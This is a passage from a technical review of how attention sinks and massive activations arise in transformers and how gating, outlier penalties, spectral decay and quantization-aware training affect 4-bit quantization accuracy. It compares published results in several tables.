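The gap in step 2 can be moderate. Suppose a head puts 99% of its weight on a sink and spreads the rest over 4,095 other tokens with equal scores. The gap g then satisfies 4,095 · exp(−g) = 0.01/0.99, so g is about 12.9. Raising the sink's share to 99.9% takes a gap of about 15.2. The gradient in step 4 also fades as the gap grows, because the derivative of a token's weight pᵢ with respect to another token's score zⱼ is −pᵢpⱼ, which shrinks along with pᵢ. The argument explains why training keeps pushing towards larger gaps, but it doesn't show that activations have to reach the thousands.

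*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations lead to attention sinks in trained Llama and Qwen models. After normalization, the tokens with massive activations become nearly identical, and their keys usually vary in only one or two dimensions. An attention head can then learn queries that match this fixed key whatever the text.

The first token reliably produces a massive activation because it can attend only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, which moves it towards the direction that triggers the activation. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

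### Three ways to let a head do nothing

If heads produce outliers because they can't output zero, giving them an easier way to do so should help. Clipped softmax, the first of two remedies from Bondarenko and colleagues, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off the ends:

clip( (ζ − γ) · softmax(z) + γ, 0, 1 )

The constant ζ is at least 1 and γ is at most 0. With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, a weight p becomes 1.03p − 0.03, and every weight below 0.029 is clipped to exactly zero. A clipped weight has no gradient, so the pressure in step 4 stops. Only the exact zeros matter, because raising ζ to allow exact ones, with γ at zero, left BERT as fragile under quantization as before.

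Gated attention leaves softmax alone and multiplies its output:

sigmoid(G(x)) ⊙ ( softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V )

G is a small learned network that takes the layer's input, and the sigmoid maps its result to a number between 0 and 1. A result of −5 cuts the head's output to 0.7% of its original size, so the head can contribute almost nothing without an extreme attention score.

A learned sink adds one term to the softmax denominator:

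pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(s) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here s is a number the model learns for each head. The weights now add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to no token. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models have learned sinks, and *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports neither attention sinks nor massive activations on their real tokens. A few channels were still large for most tokens.

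Bondarenko and colleagues trained three small models with clipped softmax and gated attention, then quantized them to W8A8 with fixed activation ranges. The table gives perplexity for the language models BERT and OPT-125M, and accuracy for the image classifier ViT.

| Model | Attention | Largest activation | Before rounding | W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
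| BERT | Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M | Ordinary | 340 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | Clipped | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M | Gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| ViT | Ordinary | 359 | 80.75% | 69.24% |
| ViT | Clipped | 73.7 | 80.89% | 79.77% |
| ViT | Gated | 79.8 | 81.01% | 79.82% |

The ViT comparison isn't quite fair, because the two treated versions also had an extra normalization layer near the input. An ordinary ViT with that layer scored 79.62% at W8A8, almost as high as the treated versions. Gating without the extra layer reached 79.16%, so either change alone was enough to keep accuracy high after quantization. The treated OPT models also had weight decay on their normalization gains, but gating worked nearly as well without it, reaching a perplexity of 16.25.

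Gating also helped larger OPT models, though less completely. At 1.3 billion parameters, W8A8 quantization raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 12.1 to 990 and the gated model's from 12.2 to 30. A model whose perplexity more than doubles at 8 bits is unlikely to remain usable when quantized the same way to 4 bits. Bondarenko and colleagues didn't test activations below 6 bits. At 6 bits, BERT's perplexity was 42.8 with ordinary attention, 6.64 with clipped softmax and 5.90 with gating.

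### What clipped softmax costs

Before quantization, clipped BERT had a slightly better perplexity than ordinary BERT, but it did much worse after fine-tuning. In *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, Liao and Monz (2024) fine-tuned both versions, without quantization, on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Ordinary BERT averaged 81.7 and clipped BERT averaged 68.1.

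They attribute the problem to text length. Clipped softmax subtracts a fixed amount, set by γ, from every attention weight, but the average weight depends on the number of tokens. BERT was trained on 128 tokens at a time with γ = −0.025. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.008, and clipping turns them all into zeros. Over 16 tokens, each weight is 0.063, and the clipped weights still add up to 0.625. The same head therefore outputs nothing on long texts but still contributes on short ones, and fine-tuning tasks contain texts of many lengths.

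If clipping removes nothing, the weights over T tokens add up to ζ + (T − 1)γ. Liao and Monz's normalized clipped softmax keeps this quantity at a constant β by adjusting γ to the length:

γ = (β − ζ) / (T − 1)

The BERT experiment used β = −2.175, the value that the original settings imply at 128 tokens. Attention weights can't add up to a negative number, so the assumption behind the formula fails at this setting, but the formula still makes clipping more consistent across lengths. Using it raised the GLUE average to 73.8, which recovers less than half of the loss, so text length may not be the only cause.

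Length may also explain the failure on OPT. In a causal model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the tenth token attends to ten tokens and the five-hundredth to five hundred, but the original method clips them all equally. Setting T to each token's position brought OPT-125M's perplexity back to 15.86 before quantization and to 18.33 at W8A8, better than the ordinary model's 21.18 at W8A8. It did not remove the outliers, though, as the largest activation fell only from 340 to 241. At 350 million parameters, the normalized version was much worse at W8A8 than ordinary softmax. These results provide no evidence that clipping would work in a modern language model.

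### Gated attention in large models

Gating has scaled much better. Qiu and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared about 30 variants, mostly in a 15-billion-parameter model with 2.5 billion parameters active per token. The models in this table were trained on 400 billion tokens. The third column shows the largest activation in each layer's output, averaged across layers.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
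|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On the attention output, one per channel | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the attention output, one per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| On the attention output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On the attention output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the attention output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

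The last row is good evidence for the do-nothing account, because a gate that can halve a head's output but not bring it close to zero leaves the sink almost unchanged. In the best variant, the average gate value was 0.116, so most gates are nearly shut most of the time. Gates also have to respond to the current token and differ between heads.

Gating also improved perplexity. Extra parameters can't explain this, because one gate per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and achieves most of the gain. Gating slowed training by less than 2% and allowed higher learning rates. In one comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter model diverged at a learning rate that worked well for the gated version.

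*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* shows that an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model depends on large values in its residual stream. Clipping them to a magnitude of 100 made training diverge. With gated attention, the same model trained successfully with clipping at 10, and its loss was only 0.003 higher than without clipping.

With no other intervention, though, the gated model still produced activations as large as 2,800, compared with 6,000 without the gate. Qwen3-Next, a released model with gated attention, has weak sinks and no prominent massive activations, but its channel 1572 consistently has larger activations than any other channel across tokens. *A Unified View* calls this kind of channel outlier a "residual sink". Gating lets attention heads output almost nothing, but the channel outliers seem to serve the normalization layers rather than attention.

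### Tests with 4-bit activations

The 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* credits gating with making low-bit quantization work where it would otherwise fail, but notes that the field has no standard way to compare gated models. There is little evidence at 4 bits. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Sun, Canziani and colleagues reported quantized scores, though both groups measured sinks, activations and accuracy.

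*A Unified View* reports W4A4 results, in NVFP4, for models with 24.6 billion parameters. Quantization lowered average accuracy on eleven benchmarks from 52.7% to 50.9% with gated attention alone, and from 54.8% to 53.4% with GatedNorm, the gate on the normalization layers. The drops differed more on MGSM, a set of multilingual math problems, where the first model lost 7.4 points and the second lost 2.9.

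These figures suggest that GatedNorm helps, but we can't tell from them what gated attention contributes, because every model in the comparison had it. The models also use softmax attention in only one layer out of four. A loss of 1.8 points isn't remarkable, given that Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 2.5 points in Zhang and colleagues' MXFP4 tests, though on other benchmarks.

A third version used PreAffine, which multiplies the stream by a learned vector just before normalization, so the vector can supply the large values. This roughly halved the largest activation, from 1,960 to 988, but the model lost 3.2 points at W4A4, more than either of the other two versions.

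### Sinks without outliers

The outlier-free model that Park and colleagues trained still has attention sinks, so sinks do not inevitably cause massive activations.

They attribute this to softmax depending only on the differences between scores, so a sink scoring 0 among tokens at −13 gets the same weight as a sink scoring 13 among tokens at 0. In the Adam model, most tokens had negative scores, and the sink heads' queries and keys had very large values in a few channels. In the outlier-free model, the scores were more balanced and the magnitudes were spread over many channels.

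Spreading an attention gap across channels keeps the individual query and key values small. In a head with 128 channels, the model divides each query–key dot product by √128, so a gap of 13 requires the dot products to differ by about 147. One channel can supply that difference if its query and key values are both about 12. If all 128 channels contribute equally, values of about 1.07 are enough.

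Park and colleagues say this challenges Bondarenko and colleagues, who they say attribute outliers to scores approaching negative infinity. But step 2 of Bondarenko and colleagues' argument is already about the difference between two scores. The weak point is step 3, which assumes that a large difference requires a large activation. Park and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and they examined the two models without modifying them.

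Sun, Canziani and colleagues did make such changes in 7-billion-parameter models they trained on 100 billion tokens. Their sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the model's heads, so it isn't comparable with the share of attention in the Qwen table.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate per channel, depends on the input | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
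| Gate per channel, same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Attention sinks and massive activations don't depend on each other. The extra RMSNorm and DynamicTanh, a function that squashes each channel separately, remove most of the massive activations but leave the sinks. In the last row, sinks became much rarer and the largest activation grew tenfold when the model trained only on predictions with a long preceding text.

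The most plausible explanation is that sinks form because attention heads need a way to do nothing, and that massive activations are an easy way to produce sinks in a model with ordinary normalization and Adam. An input-dependent gate lets a head do nothing without a sink, so both sinks and massive activations shrink. Better normalization or a different optimizer removes the massive activations but not the need for sinks, which still form some other way.

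DynamicTanh may be more harmful than the table suggests. In *A Unified View*, it diverged at the ordinary learning rate of 0.0043 and had a much higher loss even at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a base rate of 0.0003, which may be why they saw no harm.

### Replacing softmax with linear attention

Linear attention drops softmax and keeps a running summary of earlier keys and values, so no set of weights has to add up to 1. In *A Unified View*'s 2-billion-parameter comparison, the largest activation was 6,000 with softmax attention, 1,800 with softmax in a quarter of the layers, and 510 with linear attention throughout, but the persistently large channels remained.

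In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked outliers through training runs that used 4-bit numbers for most matrix multiplications. They compared Qwen3-1.7B, which uses softmax attention, with GLA-1.3B, which uses gated linear attention. Across whole tensors, GLA had lighter tails, and its weight kurtosis settled near 1.1 while Qwen's rose above 2. But within the small blocks in which NVFP4 rounds, GLA's kurtosis still had sharp spikes. Heavy tails also appear in a larger hybrid model with 27 billion parameters, for which *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) reports a kurtosis of 1,564 for the inputs to the linear-attention layers and 1,809 for the inputs to the softmax layers.

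Dong, Fan and colleagues name three sources of outliers:

- **Softmax.** During Qwen's training, the largest attention score rose from 4 to 10 as attention became more concentrated. This fits the do-nothing argument, and the size is close to the gap of 13 calculated earlier.
- **The gate in linear attention.** This gate decides how much of the running summary to keep. Erasing the summary takes an input of about −120, and keeping it takes a large positive one, so the gate has the same difficulty as softmax in reaching its limits. Its activations reached 350.
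- **SwiGLU.** The gate and up weights became more aligned during training, as Fishman and colleagues had found in FP8, and more so in Qwen than in GLA.

The evidence for these sources is mostly correlational, as Dong, Fan and colleagues acknowledge, and the two models differ in more than their attention.

They also measured each layer's sensitivity to rounding relative to its number of parameters. In Qwen, the value projection was the most sensitive, scoring 0.143 against 0.039 for the next most sensitive layer. In GLA, they single out the output projection, but its score of 0.058 is barely above the key projection's 0.057. They attribute the sensitivity to these layers' position after the query–key step, but the value projection does not come after that step, since it reads the same normalized stream as the queries and keys.

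How outliers moved during training was more useful. Early on, they drifted from channel to channel, but later they settled in a small, fixed set of "hot" channels. Dong, Fan and colleagues used this pattern to design a training recipe that keeps the most sensitive projection in 16 bits and adds the hot channels' rounding errors back into the product, leaving only the small joint error in those channels.

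For GLA-1.3B trained on 60 billion tokens, standard NVFP4 training ended with a loss 0.94% higher than 16-bit training. The new recipe cut the gap to 0.59% but took 8.6% more training time. The benchmark scores are harder to trust because, with the Gated DeltaNet architecture, the 16-bit model averaged 39.5% and the standard NVFP4 model 53.2%, which suggests that something went wrong with the 16-bit run.

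## Can a penalty or quantization during training suppress outliers?

A penalty and quantization during training can both shrink outliers, but the best W4A4 results for language models come from quantization during training. A penalty called TWEO keeps the largest activation at about 20 and adds almost no training time. That is enough for 8-bit activations, but its developers haven't tested it at W4A4. Either approach can also make quantization harder elsewhere in the model. In an early experiment, a model trained with 4-bit activations ended up with weights that were harder to round.

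### How the difficulty moves into the weights

In *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 50 billion tokens of training. Outlier channels appeared early, mostly in inputs from the residual stream. The largest had averages far from zero, not just a wider spread than ordinary channels.

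Because outliers form early, Nrusimha and colleagues quantized the activations from the start of training. They gave each linear layer's input a lower limit c⁻ and an upper limit c⁺. In the forward pass, the model cuts off anything outside the limits and rounds the rest to one of 16 evenly spaced levels:

step = (c⁺ − c⁻) / 15

The limits usually start at −4 and 4, which gives a step of 0.53, and gradient descent then adjusts them. Widening the range preserves more of the large values but makes the steps coarser. An activation outside the limits receives no gradient through that layer, so the layer doesn't push it further out.

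The weights stayed in 16 bits during this training, so the result was a W16A4 model. After 20 billion tokens, its perplexity on web text was 24.30, close to the ordinary model's 23.57. But when Nrusimha and colleagues then rounded its weights to 4 bits, its performance degraded more than an ordinary model's does.

For example, suppose a channel usually has a value of 40 and its weight for some output is 0.05, so it contributes 2 to that output. If the layer now clips the channel at 4, the weight must be 0.5 to contribute the same amount. Suppose the other weights for that output are no larger than 0.1. With one scale per output channel, the 4-bit step grows from 0.1/7 = 0.014 to 0.5/7 = 0.071, and every weight smaller than 0.036 rounds to zero. The outlier has moved from the activations to the weights, where it causes the same kind of rounding error. SmoothQuant also shifts difficulty from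 activations to weights, but it controls how much. Here nothing in the training loss discouraged large weights, because the weights were never rounded during training.

### A kurtosis penalty on each layer's output

Nrusimha and colleagues tried penalizing the kurtosis of the weights and the size of the largest weight, but training became unstable unless the penalty was too weak to have much effect. Quantizing the weights during training as well gave much worse models.

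An indirect penalty worked better. Very large weights on one input channel tend to produce a few very large outputs, so they penalized the kurtosis of each layer's output y:

penalty = 10⁻⁵ · sum over tokens of [ Σ(yᵢ − μ)⁴ / (σ⁴ + ε) ]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's outputs. The penalty is only loosely related to the weights. If a channel's weights were all equally large, its contribution to the outputs wouldn't have a heavy tail, and the penalty would hardly increase. It does increase when a few weights are extreme.

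The table gives perplexity on web text for five versions of the 1-billion-parameter model, each trained on 20 billion tokens. "Clamped" means the model trained with the limits learned in QAT but without rounding.

| Training | W16A16 | W16A4 | W4A4, GPTQ | W4A4, round-to-nearest | W3A4, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.57 | – | 113,233 | 11,855 | 11,755 |
| Clamped | 23.73 | – | 378 | 423 | 568 |
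| Kurtosis penalty | 23.72 | – | 8,720 | 8,140 | 10,235 |
| QAT on activations | – | 24.30 | 25.32 | 27.76 | 32.56 |
| QAT and kurtosis penalty | – | 24.10 | 24.57 | 24.90 | 26.83 |

Round-to-nearest weight quantization raised the QAT model's perplexity by 14% when it was trained without the penalty and by 3% when it was trained with it. With GPTQ, the increases were 4% without the penalty and 2% with it. GPTQ also raised the ordinary model's perplexity by 2% when its activations stayed in 16 bits, so the penalty made the QAT model's weights roughly as easy to quantize as the ordinary model's. Without the penalty, rounding activations degraded the QAT model far less than the ordinary one, but rounding weights degraded it more.

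The penalty alone barely helped with 4-bit activations. The penalty also helped less in a 300-million-parameter model, where it made little difference with 3-bit weights and round-to-nearest quantization (45.04 with the penalty, 44.73 without).

Starting QAT early also seems to matter. When Nrusimha and colleagues fine-tuned a finished 300-million-parameter model with QAT for a billion tokens, its W4A4 perplexity was still 16% above the original model's. The model had difficulty learning to clip its outliers, and longer fine-tuning didn't help.

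### TWEO

TWEO (Transformers Without Extreme Outliers) penalizes large activations directly. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that extreme outliers come from the structure of the trained weights, not from the data. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, the largest activation in each text averaged 1,622 for random tokens and 1,690 for real text. With randomly initialized weights, real text produced no activation above 10.

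This shows that a trained model can produce outliers without meaningful text, though the data may still have helped form the weights. The result is also consistent with the do-nothing account of attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that almost any token produces a massive activation when it comes first, so a model that had learned to make attention sinks this way would also produce outliers on random tokens.

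Liang and colleagues then trace how the weights produce an outlier. Leaving out the nonlinearity, a feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by an up-projection A and then by a down-projection. Let w be the down-projection's row for output channel k, and write A in terms of its singular values sᵢ and directions uᵢ and vᵢ. The output is then

yₖ = sum over i of sᵢ · (w·uᵢ) · (vᵢ·x)

A single term becomes very large when w aligns with uᵢ, the input aligns with vᵢ, and the singular value is large. In an image model with an outlier of 880, the first term was 18.189 × (−9.1847) × (−5.6165), or about 938. Including the nonlinearity brought it to 884. This calculation accounts for the outlier's size, but not for why training aligns the weights. Fishman and colleagues found that the gate and up weights also align in SwiGLU models, which would amplify the effect further.

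The penalty applies to the residual stream after every block:

penalty = 0.01 · average over blocks, tokens and channels of (|a| / 3)⁴

Raising activations to the fourth power makes the penalty tiny for ordinary values and very large for extreme ones. In a model with 24 blocks and 1,024 channels that processes 1,024 tokens, one activation of 1,000 after one block adds about 4.9 to the loss, more than the whole next-token loss of a reasonable model, while one activation of 20 adds less than a millionth. Liu's penalty on register channels, by contrast, grows only linearly above its threshold.

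Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of several sizes with and without the penalty. The table gives the largest activation seen in training and the perplexity under three conditions. In the W8A8 column, each weight matrix and each activation tensor has a single fixed scale, and the residual stream is also in 8 bits. The 16-bit and W8A8 figures for the largest model come from the supplement to *TWEO*.

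| Model | Training | Largest activation | 16 bits | Trained in FP8 | W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | Ordinary | 823 | 20.04 | 169.81 | 86.60 |
| 124 million | TWEO | 17 | 18.68 | 19.26 | 20.82 |
| 1.5 billion | Ordinary | 32,889 | 13.84 | 93.28 | 1,873 |
| 1.5 billion | TWEO | 19 | 12.39 | 12.58 | 13.09 |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | – | 12.49 | 67.12 | 5,463 |
| 7 billion | TWEO | 20 | 12.02 | 12.02 | 12.93 |

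Stable FP8 training is the most useful result. At 7 billion parameters, it ran 36% faster than 16-bit training, and the penalty added only 1–2% to training time. The FP8 setup was deliberately difficult, with one scale per tensor and even the normalization and final output layers in FP8, so its failure without TWEO doesn't mean that more careful FP8 recipes fail.

The improvement in 16-bit perplexity is less certain. Two of the ordinary models, with 350 and 774 million parameters, collapsed during 16-bit training, and Liang and colleagues report each model's best checkpoint from before the collapse. A more stable baseline might have matched TWEO.

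The W8A8 comparison also makes ordinary models look worse than they would in normal use, because it quantizes the residual stream, which most quantization methods leave in 16 bits. When Liang and colleagues kept it in 16 bits and applied SmoothQuant to the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose only from 13.84 to 14.01 with one scale per token. TWEO's large advantage appears when the residual stream is also in 8 bits, particularly with one scale for a whole tensor.

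*TWEO* reports no W4A4 results and mentions that precision only as future work. The lowest precision it tests is W6A6, on image classifiers. Ordinary models became useless at W6A6, while the accuracy loss in models trained with TWEO varied widely. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 80.8% for Swin-B (88 million parameters), but from 81.4% to 51.7% for Swin-T (28 million). Their largest activations after training were 16 and 15, respectively, so a low maximum did not guarantee a small accuracy loss even at 6 bits.

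A maximum of 20 is still large for 4-bit quantization. If a whole tensor shares one scale, the step is 20/7, or about 2.9, and values with magnitude below about 1.4 round to zero. Using one scale per token would help, and so would normalizing before each linear layer. But GPT-2 has no SwiGLU, so these experiments don't show whether a penalty on the residual stream would help the down-projection, where SwiGLU models produce many of their extreme values.

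### Selective Spectral Decay

A third method targets the singular values that appear in the TWEO calculation. *S2D* introduces Selective Spectral Decay, which its developers apply when fine-tuning a finished model, not in pretraining. They start with a way to measure how much of an activation comes from a weight matrix's largest singular values. If W has singular values σᵣ with directions uᵣ and vᵣ, output i is the sum of the terms σᵣuᵢᵣ(vᵣ·x). The Principal Component Dominance Ratio is the share of the top k terms:

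PCDRₖ = (sum of |terms| for the top k) / (sum of all |terms|)

*S2D* applied this measure to the largest activations in three image encoders of the same architecture: CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. In CLIP's fifth layer, the largest singular value was 3.1 and accounted for 5% of the outlier. In SigLIP2's fifth layer, it was 10.8 and accounted for 93%. The first layer showed no such concentration in any of the three models. *S2D* attributes the trend to longer pretraining with AdamW, but the encoders also differ in their training data and objectives.

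Ordinary weight decay pulls every singular value down in proportion to its size. Selective Spectral Decay instead adds

λ · σᵣ²

to the pull on each selected singular value, so a value of 10 feels 100 times the force on a value of 1, not 10 times. The method selects only layers where three or fewer singular values account for at least 95% of the largest activation, and it decays only those values. The selection is essential. When the developers decayed every layer without it, SigLIP2's W4A4 accuracy on ImageNet fell to 40.1%, well below the 65.6% it reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

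With selection, fine-tuning for ten epochs left 16-bit accuracy at 85.0%. It raised W4A4 accuracy from 65.6% to 73.0% with ERQ, a quantization method that corrects for rounding errors in both weights and activations. With two other methods, W4A4 accuracy rose less, from 37.4% to 41.4% and from 3.4% to 3.9%, but W5A5 accuracy rose by 32 and 18 points. Reducing outliers made the models easier to quantize, but accuracy at 4 bits still depended heavily on the quantization method.

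The outliers shrank but didn't disappear. The largest activation in the ninth layer fell from 1,166 to 615, and in the fifth from 176 to 60. In object detection, a harder task, the W4A4 score rose from 1.8 to 16.6, but the 16-bit score was about 50.

The evidence for language models is thin. *S2D* reports one small test, of Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned and scored on GSM8K math problems. At W6A6 the decay raised accuracy from 17.8% to 19.8%, and in full precision it lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 28.2%. The test didn't go below 6 bits. *S2D* also reports results for a model that combines SigLIP2 with the same language model. With the decay, its W4A4 score on GQA, a set of questions about images, rose from 35.3 to 40.1. But its unquantized score rose more, from 47.6 to 55.4, so the treated model lost more to quantization than the untreated one.

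### Learning to tolerate rounding

A penalty changes the activations during training, and the model is quantized afterward. Quantization-aware training (QAT) rounds values during training, so the model can learn to predict well on a particular quantization grid even if some outliers remain.

The clamped model in Nrusimha and colleagues' table was trained with the same activation limits as the QAT model but without rounding, which helps separate the effects of limiting the range and training with rounding. Its W4A4 perplexity was 378, compared with 25.32 for QAT. On a logarithmic scale, limiting the range removed most of the perplexity increase caused by quantization, but the model was usable only if it was also trained with rounded activations.

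QAT reduces some outliers as a side effect. In *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 268 QAT experiments on Llama-style models, most with 74 to 595 million parameters. They saw no need for further suppression at the inputs to the attention, gate and up projections, because QAT had lowered kurtosis enough there. At the down-projection's input, QAT lowered kurtosis only from 123 to 89.

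They fitted a formula for how much higher the loss is after W4A4 training than after 16-bit training:

extra loss = 0.158 · D^0.0745 · (log₂ G)^0.778 / N^0.219

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and G the number of values that share a scale. For 595 million parameters, 100 billion tokens and groups of 128, the formula gives a loss increase of 0.057 nats, or a 6% rise in perplexity. The increase is smaller for larger models and grows with longer training and larger groups.

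To separate the two sources of error, they also trained W4A16 and W16A4 models. The extra loss at W4A4 was about 0.9 times the sum of the extra losses at W4A16 and W16A4, so the errors from weights and activations are nearly additive. Activations always contributed more than weights, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 with groups of 32. Keeping only the down-projection's input in 8 bits cut the extra loss at W4A4 by 20.5% with groups of 32 and by 42.9% with groups of 256. After that change, weights and activations contributed about equally. The down-projection therefore remains the main obstacle in QAT, even though the model can adapt throughout training.

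QAT also ties the model to the quantization grid it was trained with. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that turning off the quantization in a W4A4 model doesn't restore the quality of a 16-bit model, and can make the model worse. A model trained with an outlier penalty can run at any precision, although it may lose quality at lower precisions.

### QAT for current reasoning models

More recent work applies QAT to finished models in 4-bit floating-point formats. *ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. It found that most failures in 4 bits come from tokens the model normally predicts with high confidence, such as digits and operators. Rounding rarely changes the most likely token at these positions, but it flattens the probabilities, so the model occasionally samples a wrong digit, which can ruin a long calculation.

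ReQAT has three parts:

- **Repeated examples.** The model first fine-tunes in 16 bits, then goes through QAT on 70 million tokens of the same worked solutions. Having already learned the solutions, it can spend more of the second stage on the sensitive tokens.
- **An entropy penalty.** An extra term in the loss makes confident predictions more confident, which counteracts the flattening.
- **Preparation for quantization.** Before QAT, Lee and colleagues rescale and shift the attention keys so that they fit a 4-bit cache better. For MXFP4, they also rotate the activations within blocks.

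The table gives accuracy in percent on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the best result where Lee and colleagues tried several training lengths.

| Method | 16 bits | MXFP4 W4A16 | MXFP4 W4A4 | NVFP4 W4A4KV4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.8 | 50.4 | 44.0 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then rounding | 65.5 | 57.7 | 49.5 | 55.8 |
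| Ordinary QAT | – | 62.3 | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| ReQAT | – | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

Going from W4A16 to W4A4 in MXFP4 lowered accuracy by 6.4 points for the original model, 4.3 for the ordinary QAT model and 2.1 for the ReQAT model. Training with rounding therefore reduces the accuracy lost to 4-bit activations, as well as raising accuracy overall.

ReQAT slightly outperforms 16-bit fine-tuning, but it trained on each worked solution more than once and used an entropy penalty, while the 16-bit model did neither. The result therefore doesn't show that rounding improves reasoning. ReQAT did less well on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 48.8% after 16-bit fine-tuning, 34.1% after rounding and 41.9% with ReQAT in NVFP4 W4A4KV4.

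The down-projection again caused major difficulty. In MXFP4 W4A4, leaving it unquantized substantially lowered the training loss. Rotating the activations within blocks gave nearly the same loss with every layer in 4 bits. Lee and colleagues didn't consider rotation necessary for NVFP4, whose blocks are half as long and have more precise scales.

They succeeded with a finished model, whereas Nrusimha and colleagues' attempt at QAT fine-tuning failed. The most likely reasons for the success are the much larger model and the separate scale for every 16 or 32 values, which leaves less outlier damage for training to repair.

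### Cost and results compared

| Method | Stage | Extra training cost | Lowest precision tested | Quality before full quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAT with kurtosis penalty | Pretraining | QAT lowers throughput by 11–13% | W3A4 | 2% higher perplexity, with activations already in 4 bits |
| TWEO | Pretraining | 1–2% more time for language models, 3% for image models | W8A8 for language, W6A6 for images | Better perplexity, but some baselines were unstable |
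| Selective Spectral Decay | Fine-tuning | An 18-second calculation every 100 steps | W4A4 for images (W3A4 with QAT), W6A6 for language | Unchanged on ImageNet, 1 point lower on GSM8K |
| ReQAT | Fine-tuning | QAT on 70 million tokens | W4A4KV4 | Not measured, since the model is meant to run in 4 bits |

The 11–13% figure for QAT depends on custom GPU code. With a standard compiler, training ran at about half its normal speed. The calculation in Selective Spectral Decay adds up to about 75 minutes over a full fine-tuning run on eight GPUs, but most of it can run in parallel with training. How much TWEO reduces quality may also depend on the task. In image-generating models, it made the pictures slightly worse even with a much weaker penalty.

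QAT has the strongest results for W4A4 language models. Nrusimha and colleagues' best model lost 0.05 nats with round-to-nearest weights, in line with the formula from Chen, Zhang and colleagues. A model trained with Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which never simulates rounding, lost 0.55 nats with plain rounding and 0.18 with a Hadamard transform. The models differ in size, training data and test text, so the comparison is rough, but the tenfold gap suggests that simulating rounding during training adds a large benefit beyond suppressing outliers.

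The two approaches can also work together. Adding Selective Spectral Decay to QAT on SigLIP2 raised W4A4 accuracy by 3.9 points over QAT alone. None of these studies includes the equivalent test for language models, which would be to pretrain with TWEO and then apply QAT.

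## Do fewer outliers reliably mean better W4A4 accuracy?

Fewer outliers do not reliably mean better W4A4 accuracy. The model with the fewest outliers in Park and colleagues' ablation was also the most accurate at W4A4, but when models differ less in outliers, the one with fewer is often less accurate. When Vlassis and colleagues compared six optimizers, Muon produced the smallest outliers by one measure and some of the worst W4A4 results, while Shampoo produced the largest outliers and mostly did best. Their explanation is that the final error depends on how a model's layers pass on rounding errors, as well as on the initial size of those errors.

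### Six optimizers at the same loss

A better optimizer usually produces a better model, which has more accuracy to lose when quantized. To make the comparison fair, Vlassis and colleagues quantized checkpoints that had the same validation loss. They trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on roughly 20 tokens per parameter and, at each size, matched the checkpoints at the lowest loss that every optimizer could reach.

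The optimizers were AdamW, Muon, SOAP, Shampoo, Scion and PSGD. Scion orthogonalizes the gradient as Muon does. Shampoo and PSGD multiply the gradient on both sides by matrices estimated from earlier gradients. Vlassis and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and model size, but used only AdamW, Muon and Shampoo to train models with 1.5 billion parameters.

The quantization used round-to-nearest with one scale per weight row and one per token, and no rotation or calibration. The table gives the loss on held-out text and the average accuracy on PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, where guessing would score about 33%. Before quantization, the loss was about 2.75 at 760 million parameters and 2.6 at 1.5 billion.

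| Optimizer | Accuracy at W4A4, 760 million | Loss at W4A4, 760 million | Accuracy at W4A4, 1.5 billion | Loss at W4A4, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 59.26% | 3.217 | 63.88% | 3.639 |
| AdamW | 59.22% | 3.480 | 62.51% | 3.769 |
| Scion | 53.74% | 3.759 | – | – |
| PSGD | 52.11% | 3.776 | – | – |
| Muon | 50.00% | 4.928 | 47.75% | 9.725 |
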